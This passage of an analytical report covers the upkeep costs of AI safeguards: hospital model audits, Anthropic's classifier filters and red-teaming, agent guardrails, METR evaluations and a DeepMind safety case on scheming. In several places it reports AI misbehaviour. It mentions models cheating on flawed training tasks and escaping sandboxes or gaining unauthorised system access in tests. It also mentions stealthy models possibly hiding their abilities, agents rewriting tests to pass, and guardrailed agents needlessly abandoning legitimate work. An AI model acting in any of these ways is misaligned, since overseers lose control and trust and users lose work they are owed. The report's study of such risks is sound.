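| Inpatient oncology | 2 | 88 | 43 |
| Hospital medicine | 2 | 111 | 81 |
| Average | | 115 | 75 |

Lu and colleagues' audit of two models took about 344 hours across three departments, spread over eight to ten months. KFF Health News reports the audit as taking 115 hours, which is the average for one department. Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take about 75 hours per department because they could reuse their code.

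Using doctors' answers was faster than tracking actual deaths would have been, but less reliable. Doctors can misjudge a patient's chances of survival, and some could see the Stanford model's alerts while answering.

The number of patients an audit needs depends mostly on how common the outcome is. Lu and colleagues wanted to compare the number of cases observed with the number the model predicted, to within roughly 30%. If a share p of patients have the outcome, the required sample is about

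(1 − p)/(p × 0.151²)

where 0.151 sets the precision. That comes to 176 patients if 20% have the outcome, but about 1,400 if only 3% do, which is close to the rate of sepsis in the four health systems. Checking a group that makes up a tenth of patients would take ten times as many.

A 75-hour audit costs a modest sum, about $6,400 at $85 an hour. But hospitals that use AI reported an average of 9.4 different uses in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analysed a survey of 2,203 hospitals. Auditing one tool for each use every year would take about 700 hours, or more than a third of a full-time job, not including time spent fixing problems.

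There is much less evidence on whole monitoring budgets. Wang and Wang cite a 2026 review of 117 economic studies of health AI, of which only 57% reported operating costs and 28% reported the cost of putting the system into use. None of the hospital projects they examined provides a complete total. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, another review, warns that economic studies of health AI often omit retraining and monitoring, so they can overstate the financial return.

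One of the few published running costs comes from three hospitals in Taiwan, where a language model drafts nurses' shift handover notes. The model cost $1,871 to $2,464 a month to run and saved an estimated 474 to 981 staff hours. The hospitals did not measure monitoring separately. A 75-hour annual audit would add about six hours a month, a small fraction of the hours saved. A model that produces a few alerts a week would be much less likely to save enough staff time to offset the same audit.

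Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist and one of the auditors, asked KFF Health News whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. The figure was hypothetical, and nobody has measured an increase of that size.

### How many hospitals check

ASTP, the US government's health IT office, reports on a 2024 survey of whether hospitals evaluated their predictive models. About half of the invited hospitals replied, and ASTP weighted their answers to represent hospitals nationally. The table covers the 1,587 hospitals that used such models.

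| Type of check | All or most models | Some or few | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| After installation | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their AI models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. But hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a brief look at a dashboard could count as monitoring just as Stanford's audit would. The "don't know" answers are also worrying, because the respondent was typically the hospital's chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone is monitoring the models, a lapse could easily go unnoticed.

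The workload has grown since then. Richwine and colleagues found that in 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, which writes text such as visit notes. That was more than double the share a year earlier.

### Who pays

The hospital usually pays for monitoring, even when it bought the model instead of building it. Its staff have to collect outcome data, answer alerts and repair templates. US insurers mostly pay for treatment and hospital stays, so a hospital has to cover monitoring from its general income. If better predictions prevent an expensive admission, the insurer may keep much of the saving.

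A vendor could do part of the work more cheaply, because it can write the monitoring software once and use it for every customer. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift while hospitals check that the tool is safe in daily use. But drift often starts inside the hospital, and a vendor can't measure it without the hospital's outcome data. A vendor also has little commercial reason to announce that its product has got worse.

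Regulation hasn't ensured that AI tools are monitored after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, told a panel that he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Stanford's audit suggests that he was too pessimistic about the best-staffed hospitals, but few other hospitals have a team like Stanford's.

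Small hospitals are the most likely to go without monitoring. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in larger systems. ASTP also found that small and independent hospitals using such models were less likely to test them locally. Like small commuter railways, these hospitals face fixed costs, and they also have a statistical problem that more funding can't solve.

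If a model that normally flags half of the patients who die began flagging only 43%, a hospital would need records of about 400 deaths to have a good chance of detecting the change. A large cancer centre might have that many in a year, but a hospital with 40 relevant deaths a year would need ten years. Small hospitals could pool their results, as long as they use the same model in similar ways. Pooling would still miss a fault at a single site, such as a changed template.

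### The cost estimate for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical ones. For the Act's first draft, the European Commission ordered a cost estimate, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). Its headline figure for compliance was 17% of total AI investment costs, according to DataGuidance's *EU*.

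At 17%, a company investing €1m in a model would pay €170,000 to comply. The 17% figure doesn't separate one-off work, such as preparing documents, from work that recurs every year, so a hospital can't use it as an upkeep rate the way the Federal Railroad Administration used 15% a year for train protection.

A single percentage also hides differences between companies. Intellera (2022) supports regulation but reworked the estimate for small and medium-sized firms, arguing that they are less able to absorb compliance costs and that high costs could cripple them. Some of those firms supply hospitals and would either raise their prices or leave the market. But a company that already tests and documents its models properly would have less extra work.

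The real costs will take time to appear. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to National Law Review.

### Automated monitoring

Software could remove much of the labour from an audit. At Stanford, analysing the data took an average of 48 hours per department and calculating the sample size another 15, and a hospital could largely automate both. The doctors' answers took only about seven hours per department. In a position paper, Dolin and colleagues argue for statistical tests that need fewer confirmed outcomes, which would reduce the work further, but they don't measure what a hospital would save.

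The cheapest automated check raises an alarm when the model's inputs change, so nobody has to wait for outcomes. In the veterans' data, 19 inputs shifted markedly between 2016 and 2020, yet the model still identified 48% of the patients who died or entered hospital. An input alarm would have been a reasonable prompt to investigate, but weak evidence that the model had become worse at finding high-risk patients.

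Models can also update themselves. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes such models for Covid patients, whose treatment was changing quickly. But a model's successful alerts may distort the data used to retrain it. In the earlier example, doctors prevented 20 of 40 expected cases. A model retrained on those records could give such patients lower risk scores and stop flagging some of the people its alerts had protected.

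A newer idea is to have one AI system grade another's output. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the grader also changes when its developer updates it. Hospitals would have to retest it on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already graded. Clinicians would also have to review new cases, because the fixed set may no longer resemble current patients. Shah made a similar objection to models that monitor models: "How many more people are we going to need?"

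The best practical evidence for automation comes from UW Health, where dashboards and weekly staff reviews caught the fall in coding accuracy. This is only one case, and vendor employees helped write the report on it. Even there, people had to redesign the template, retrain the doctors and change how new users learned the system.

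## Filters on AI language models

Monitoring a hospital's prediction model mostly takes staff time. A filter on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, also uses computing power on every request, so its upkeep cost grows with use. AI companies run these filters to stop their models from helping people build weapons or break into computers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the added computing cost fell from about 24% in early 2025 to about 1% a year later, over several versions of its filter.

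### How a filter works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter made of two classifiers, which are models that label text, here as allowed or harmful. The first checks the user's request, and the second checks the answer as the main model writes it. After each word or piece of a word, the second classifier estimates the chance that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

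Developers start with written rules about what the model may discuss (high-school chemistry) and what it may not (how to purify restricted chemicals). A language model generates example conversations of both kinds, and the developers train the classifiers on them. To cover a new kind of misuse, they change the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

| Recurring cost | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
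| Computing | The classifiers process every request |
| Delay | Users may have to wait for a check |
| False positives | Users with harmless requests get a refusal or a worse answer |
| Human review | Staff examine flagged conversations and reports of failures |
| Retraining | Developers update the filter as misuse changes |

The computing cost of a filter depends on how much text the main model reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on two of its recent models cover files and web search results as well as the user's message. A one-line question about a long document therefore requires checking the whole document.

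Developers can avoid much of the delay by running checks while the main model works. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sometimes also shows the user an answer before the check has finished, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It can still step in afterwards, but the user may already have read something harmful.

### The first published version

Sharma and colleagues' prototype filter would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. For the next version, they expanded the list of allowed topics, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. This version blocked 95% of test attempts to get information about chemical weapons. Without the filter, the main model refused only 14%.

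Sharma and colleagues estimated that the improved filter added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. They based this on the estimated cost of processing text in a random sample of real queries, and they assumed efficient software.

Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a web page about the same research, reports that the rise was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to show how many extra refusals the filter would cause in normal use.

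### Reusing the main model's work

A separate classifier has to process text that the main model is already processing. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated the cost of using a small model to filter a larger one at about 25%. They then tested whether a filter could reuse the main model's calculations.

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. A probe uses a weighted sum of those numbers to estimate whether the text is harmful. In the tests, probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, while adding almost no computation. Retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier did slightly better than a separate classifier that added 25% to the computation.

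Some of the costs in the study are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its models' designs confidential. The attacks in the test set were aimed at other filters, so the results may be too favourable.

Probes need upkeep too. A probe works only with the model whose numbers it was trained on, so developers have to train and test a new one for each new main model.

### A cheap check before a costly one

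In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the filter. In the last two, a first check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more.

| Version | Filter's computing cost (first version = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious failures per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
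| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier that checks both together | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe first, larger classifier second | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

The cost column compares the filters with one another, not with the main model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the last version adds about 1% in total to the computing used for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The 23.7% figure from 2025 was for a smaller main model, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. But the filter's own computing use fell by more than 96% between the first and last rows, which accounts for most of the drop.

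The third version cost 5.4 times less than the second. A newer classifier with better software accounted for a factor of three, and staging and other changes accounted for the remaining factor of 1.8.

The small first classifier was still expensive because it ran on everything. It cost about a third as much per exchange as the larger one, which handled about 10% of traffic, so its share of the total was

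0.333/(0.333 + 0.10) = 77%

Replacing the smaller classifier with a probe meant the first check used almost no compute. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so total compute fell from 0.433 to about 0.055 of what running the larger classifier on all traffic would take. This eightfold reduction matches the one in the paper.

Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals during December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", in which a filter scores real traffic without changing what users see. The last version of the filter would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's web page describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the 0.38% came from the small 2025 sample and a filter with different rules. In the paper's comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two versions in between refused slightly less than the last one.

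### Did the cheaper filter protect as well?

Anthropic tested its safeguard by red-teaming, which means having people deliberately try to defeat it. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A failure counted as serious if more than five answers had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. On the last version, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They caused one serious failure, and nobody got adequate answers to all eight questions.

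The first version had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 failures on average, with a 12% chance of one or none, so the apparent improvement could be luck. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. But the results give no sign that the cheaper filter protects less well, which matters more than whether it protects better when the aim is to cut costs.

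*Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but all its authors work at Anthropic. Still, Anthropic tested the cheaper control directly, whereas Alaska Airlines lengthened the time between wear checks without examining those checks separately.

### A worked example

Suppose a company answers a million requests at one cent each, or $10,000 in total. A costly check adds 25% to the cost of a request. A probe adds 0.1%, the illustrative figure from the 2025 study, and passes 5% of requests to the costly check. The added cost is

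0.1% + 5% × 25% = 1.35%

| Arrangement | Added cost | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Costly check on every request | 25% | $2,500 |
| Small classifier (2%) on every request, costly check on 5% | 3.25% | $325 |
| Probe (0.1%) on every request, costly check on 5% | 1.35% | $135 |

With the probe, $125 of the $135 pays for the costly check, so the bill depends mostly on the share of requests the probe passes on. If that share rose to 10%, the bill would nearly double to $260. This could happen if the company broadened its rules or if users' requests drifted to different topics.

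Staging also creates a new way to miss harmful requests, because the second check runs only on requests the probe flags. If the probe catches 98% of harmful requests and the second check catches 95% of those, the system catches 93%. The company could make the probe more sensitive, but more requests would then need the second check, which takes more compute. Anthropic's last version combines the probe's and the classifier's scores for exchanges that reach the second stage. This helps because the two tend to make different mistakes.

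### What false positives cost

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the filter would refuse 500 of every million requests. At 0.38% it would refuse 3,800, and at the prototype's 44% it would refuse 440,000. Some refusals are correct, but harmful requests are rare. If ten in a million were harmful and the filter caught them all, 490 of the 500 refusals at the 0.05% rate would be false positives.

If each of the 490 false positives wasted $1 of a user's time, the total would be more than three times the $135 spent on computing. Having a person review all 500 refusals for five minutes each would take about 42 hours and cost about $3,500 at $85 an hour. A company might therefore review only a sample and learn less about the filter's mistakes.

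Anthropic accepted many false positives when it released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at first because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A less capable model answered the blocked questions, so a false positive inconvenienced users less than a refusal would have.

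The filter switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to early Anthropic data reported by Tech Jack Solutions. That is an average, and a biology student might trigger the filter every day. Business customers also do some of the work. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* tells those that connect their own software to the model to set up the switch themselves.

### Retraining

In August 2026, Anthropic updated the biology filter and cut the number of switches for biology questions by about 85% in its own tests. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Professional biology research still triggered the filter.

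Retraining a filter can increase false positives. In June, researchers at Amazon reported a weakness in Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

OpenAI uses a model that reads the written policy each time it checks something, so staff can change the policy without training a new classifier. This takes more computing, and in some recent launches safety reasoning used up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing. At that peak, if the other 84% all went to running the main models, the checks added 19% to the computing those models used. To save money, OpenAI runs small classifiers first in some areas, such as biology.

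A filter that reads the policy each time makes most sense for a new product whose rules change often. Once the rules settle and traffic grows, a trained classifier will probably be cheaper, and OpenAI has found that one trained on tens of thousands of good examples can also be more accurate.

### Guardrails for AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks with many steps, such as editing a program and running its tests. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) built a guardrail for a coding agent from records of earlier failures. The guardrail adds relevant warnings to the agent's instructions rather than acting as a classifier. One such warning is not to rewrite a test just to make it pass.

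Dai and Wang ran 100 tasks three times with the guardrail and three times without it. Every task included a trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

| | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per run | $0.158 | $0.162 |
| Average time per run | 93.3 seconds | 97.0 seconds |
| Runs with improper actions | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Runs that needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
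| Fully successful runs | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The guardrail added 2.5% to the cost of a run, compared with roughly 1% for Anthropic's latest filter and 23.7% for its first. The comparison is loose because the guardrail only advises the agent and can't block its actions. The agent also succeeded more often with the guardrail, so the cost per successful run fell from about 73 cents to 46 cents.

Needless refusals could easily cost more than the extra computing, which came to less than half a cent per run. If each refusal took a programmer five minutes to sort out, at $85 an hour, one refusal in every 1,800 runs would cost as much as the computing. In the test, the agent gave up legitimate work in about one run in five. That rate should be lower in ordinary work, where most tasks don't contain a trap.

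Small error rates add up when a filter checks each step. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, tested four guardrails on recorded actions of agents that operate a computer. The guardrails wrongly flagged 2.5% to 6.2% of safe actions. If errors were independent, a harmless task with 20 steps would have a 40% to 72% chance of at least one false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per step, the chance would be 1%.

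### What the percentages leave out

The computing percentages exclude staff, red-teaming and incident response. A search found no published figures on what companies spend on staff, human review and incident response for these filters.

In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. It also announced a team to monitor reports of serious weaknesses 24 hours a day. Filling one position around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours a week, as it does for a guard post at a nuclear plant.

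Red-teaming is the exception, because Sharma and colleagues published what they paid testers. In the test of their prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and received $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour. This total excludes the wages of the staff who ran the programme.

Most of this cost doesn't depend on how many customers a company has. In the worked example, one $95,000 test costs as much as the filter's computing on about 700 million requests. A company with only 10 million requests a year would spend $9,500 per million on the test, about 70 times what it would spend on the filter's computing. Small AI companies therefore have the same disadvantage as small commuter railways. Developers also have to repeat the test when they change the filter or the main model, much as they have to renew other safety evaluations.

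Computing may be only a small part of the cost of retraining. Chen and colleagues trained a small guardrail model in 36 GPU-hours (hours on one specialised processor), which would cost $72 at an assumed $2 an hour. Writing the rules, preparing the examples and testing the result probably cost far more.

A single incident can cost more than years of computing. After Amazon's report in June 2026, the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks without sales.

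## Keeping frontier AI evaluations and safety cases current

Before releasing a model, an AI company usually tests what it can do and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. This evidence needs upkeep, as filters do. A test result applies to one version of a model, with certain tools, in a certain setting, and may no longer hold if any of these changes.

Reactors and airliners change much more slowly than frontier AI models. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the safety argument for a reactor or an airliner is largely settled once engineers have checked it against fixed requirements, and it stays settled until the next design change or certification. The parts wear out, but engineers know what each one is supposed to do. AI developers, by contrast, discover much of what a model can do only after training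 it. Businesses that build products on another company's model also run the risk that the supplier will update it without telling them.

If a company finds that its model can't break into a corporate network, that finding is weak evidence about the next version. It may not even hold for the same version once somebody gives the model programming tools and lets it work overnight. The risk from small updates also accumulates. If each monthly update had a 3% chance of invalidating the finding, there would be a 31% chance that it no longer held after a year. The 3% is only an illustration, and the risk would probably grow as the model became more capable.

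### A test suite that models outgrew

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR gives the model software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. The method needs some tasks that the model usually fails, because otherwise METR has to guess where the success rate would drop to half.

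In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, so more than half of the new suite was new or changed. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, and models could cheat on others. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

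The new suite was soon out of date. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) called it "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could already do almost everything in it. On 8 May, 99 days after releasing it, METR warned that the suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

How long a longer suite stays useful depends on how fast models improve. If the time horizon doubles every D days, raising the suite's upper limit from H₁ to H₂ hours gains

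D × log₂(H₂/H₁) days

METR's January estimates imply a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. At that rate, raising the limit from 16 hours to 160 would gain about 14 months. With METR's estimate of 89 days since 2024, it would gain less than ten months.

### What it takes to renew the tests

Longer tasks cost more to time. The table assumes that three people complete each task at $85 an hour, and it ignores failed attempts.

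| Length of task | Cost of timing one task | Cost of timing 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $510 | $15,300 |
| 16 hours | $4,080 | $122,400 |
| 160 hours | $40,800 | $1,224,000 |

If task length had to double every 131 days to keep up with models, the cost of timing each task would rise about sevenfold a year. None of the upkeep costs in rail or nuclear power grew nearly that fast.

METR can avoid much of this cost by estimating how long a task takes, but the estimates may be poor. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task, built by the contributor, that nobody completed in METR's timed attempts. METR therefore relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they reported honestly but distrusts the arrangement.

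Cost also affects what the tasks test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's explanation that very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because timing humans on such tasks would be more expensive. Single mistakes often matter more in real work, so a cheaper suite may make models look more capable than they are.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The suite is therefore a better guide to how fast models are improving than to whether a particular model has crossed a fixed safety threshold.

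Changing the tasks can also change the results for models that haven't changed. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 minutes on METR's old task suite to 214 on the new one, while the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. METR had to retest old models to compare them with new ones, but it retested only 14 of 33, partly because some were no longer available.

METR takes at least one to two weeks to test a model. Its staff first set up access and choose the software that lets the model use tools. They then run each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. In theory the runs take a day, but equipment breaks and tasks need fixing. Several people also review runs in which the model may have cheated. METR does not give a dollar cost for this work. It has limited capacity, and its results page lists several recent models for which it had no time horizon, including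 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that measuring them is becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of them useful, so for now people still have to do this work, which is the hardest part of keeping evaluations current.

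### What companies use when tests run out

A company whose tests no longer distinguish between models needs other evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk from the model automating research was therefore very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the relevant tests were saturated, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

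In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. A safety argument can therefore get stronger over time as well as weaker, but this kind of support arrives only after people have begun using the model, and it doesn't carry over to a more capable successor.

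### Reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own situation. DeepMind cites tests suggesting that it lacks these abilities.

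*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the argument. The reviewers came from an AI governance programme, a London university and the nonprofit SaferAI. They first read the case separately, then looked for flaws in each step, worked out other ways the model could cause harm, and wrote three counter-arguments. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them.

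Barrett and colleagues found that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about how the model behaved in them, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked dangerous abilities in real use. They also found no clear statement of how long the safety case was meant to hold. This matters because DeepMind is trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe, such as understanding its own situation, which would make it more useful.

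One recommendation is that developers state how long a safety case should hold and what would invalidate it, such as a model update, a jump in ability or wider use. They should also monitor for signs that the case no longer holds. Tests for stealth need particular care because a sufficiently stealthy model could pass them by hiding what it can do.

If a model stays below an "alert threshold", DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. This works only if the gap between the two levels is larger than the progress made between tests. If the alert threshold were half the dangerous level and capabilities doubled every four months, DeepMind would have to test more often than every four months.

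Some of the criticism may be too harsh. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, which helps to counter a developer's bias but doesn't produce a balanced verdict. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to approve the model or published it only as research. One of their counterexamples, a faulty software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460m, falls short of the $1bn loss in their own definition of severe harm. But their objection about validity doesn't depend on these points, because without an end date or stated conditions, nobody can tell when the safety case needs redoing.

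The review took about four person-months, with six people working one day a week for three months. That is roughly 620 hours, which would cost about $53,000 at $85 an hour, a small sum for a large AI company. The delay is a bigger problem, because METR had already measured two newer Gemini models when the review appeared in late April 2026.

### Safety cases that update themselves

Lee and colleagues propose linking safety cases to live data to shorten this delay. Software would build the case from risk assessments and update it after each design change or round of tests. Regulators or accredited outsiders would check it, and a registry would keep each approved version so auditors could trace changes.

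Lee and colleagues acknowledge that many AI systems have no agreed correct answers to test against, so developers may have to argue that a system is no worse than what it replaces. They also acknowledge that if a supplier changes the underlying model without notice, the owner can't be sure the safety case still describes the system in use. Their case study concerns a government system for evaluating tenders, so it doesn't show whether the approach would work for the most capable models.

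Automatic updates would help most with routine evidence, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks. They would help much less when a test stops measuring what it should. For example, software would record the score from a saturated test like any other.

### A filter that was off for eleven months

Anthropic's February risk report had another weakness that no capability test would have revealed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, which made the fault hard to notice.

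Anthropic later had one of its models search the conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it corrected its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" and said other such gaps were now more likely to exist.

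The February report did not cover the contractor platforms. New model tests would not have exposed that mistake, but sending a forbidden request through each route into the model would have. Maintaining a safety case therefore has to include checking that the safeguards it relies on are switched on.

### Upkeep and repair at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the company's safety work. It was published after incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Some of the work was to fix problems after those incidents, but much of it had started earlier.

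| Work | When | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Undo three days of training after signs of cheating | February | Repair |
| Freeze changes to training tasks for about a month and recheck them | April | Overdue upkeep |
| Move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | From April | Overdue upkeep and new protection |
| Pause outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | After the incidents | Repair |
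| Check that each cybersecurity test is sealed off, and monitor it live | After the incidents | New routine upkeep |

The April freeze dealt with a maintenance backlog. Anthropic trains models partly by rewarding them for completing simulated tasks. If a task has a flaw, a model can earn the reward by cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and put them back only after fixing them. Reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false positives, which kept flawed tasks in training longer.

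To see what neglect could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several public models misbehaved less. Because the experiment concentrated the flawed tasks, it doesn't show how much harm the ordinary backlog did, but it does give Anthropic a strong reason not to let the backlog grow again.

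Anthropic did not publish what it cost to move the engineers. If 150 people spent two months on the work, that would be 25 person-years of labour, or about $4.4m at $85 an hour. Anthropic's engineers probably cost much more, and the estimate leaves out the products they would otherwise have built. The company also paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

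This effort largely missed cybersecurity tests run by outside organisations. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Until then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test records after the fact.

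The repairs have added to Anthropic's permanent upkeep. The new monitoring software will need updates, and Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model try to escape the test environment before an evaluation begins. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of such serious misbehaviour. It has since added tests for it, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules. Each incident can add another test to maintain, much as new requirements accumulated at nuclear plants.

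### Does competition weaken commitments?

A company that pauses work to improve safety bears the cost itself, while its rivals may gain customers, so every company has a reason to relax its commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. The scores don't measure whether companies follow their policies.

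Several companies also judge their own risk relative to their competitors', which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry. If two companies each allow themselves 10% more risk than the other and take turns using that allowance, the risk more than doubles in eight steps. Eight 10% extensions could likewise double a maintenance interval at Alaska Airlines.

Anthropic's policy changes in 2026 tightened some safety commitments and loosened others. In February, the company published its first risk report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. It expects to publish a new report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* adds public goals for security and other safety work. The company says that capabilities will improve rapidly and that many of the goals need coordination across departments.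 These goals are easier to postpone than conditions the company must meet before releasing a model.

By August, Anthropic had also rewritten two of its risk thresholds. According to The Next Web, one used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make new biological or chemical weapons. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models do not meet the new threshold but may give such people significant help, which suggests they might well have met the old one.

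This looks like a weaker commitment, but it doesn't prove competition caused the change. Anthropic may have decided the old wording was too broad to guide decisions. It had also delayed its products in April to improve security, months before it disclosed the incidents. Competition seems a better explanation for late upkeep, because a company rushing to train models is likely to create work faster than it can check it.

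Anthropic wants an industry-wide agreement on the pace of development, partly to prevent a race to lower standards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the Anthropic chief executive's call for a voluntary slowdown. President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

### Faster progress since October 2025

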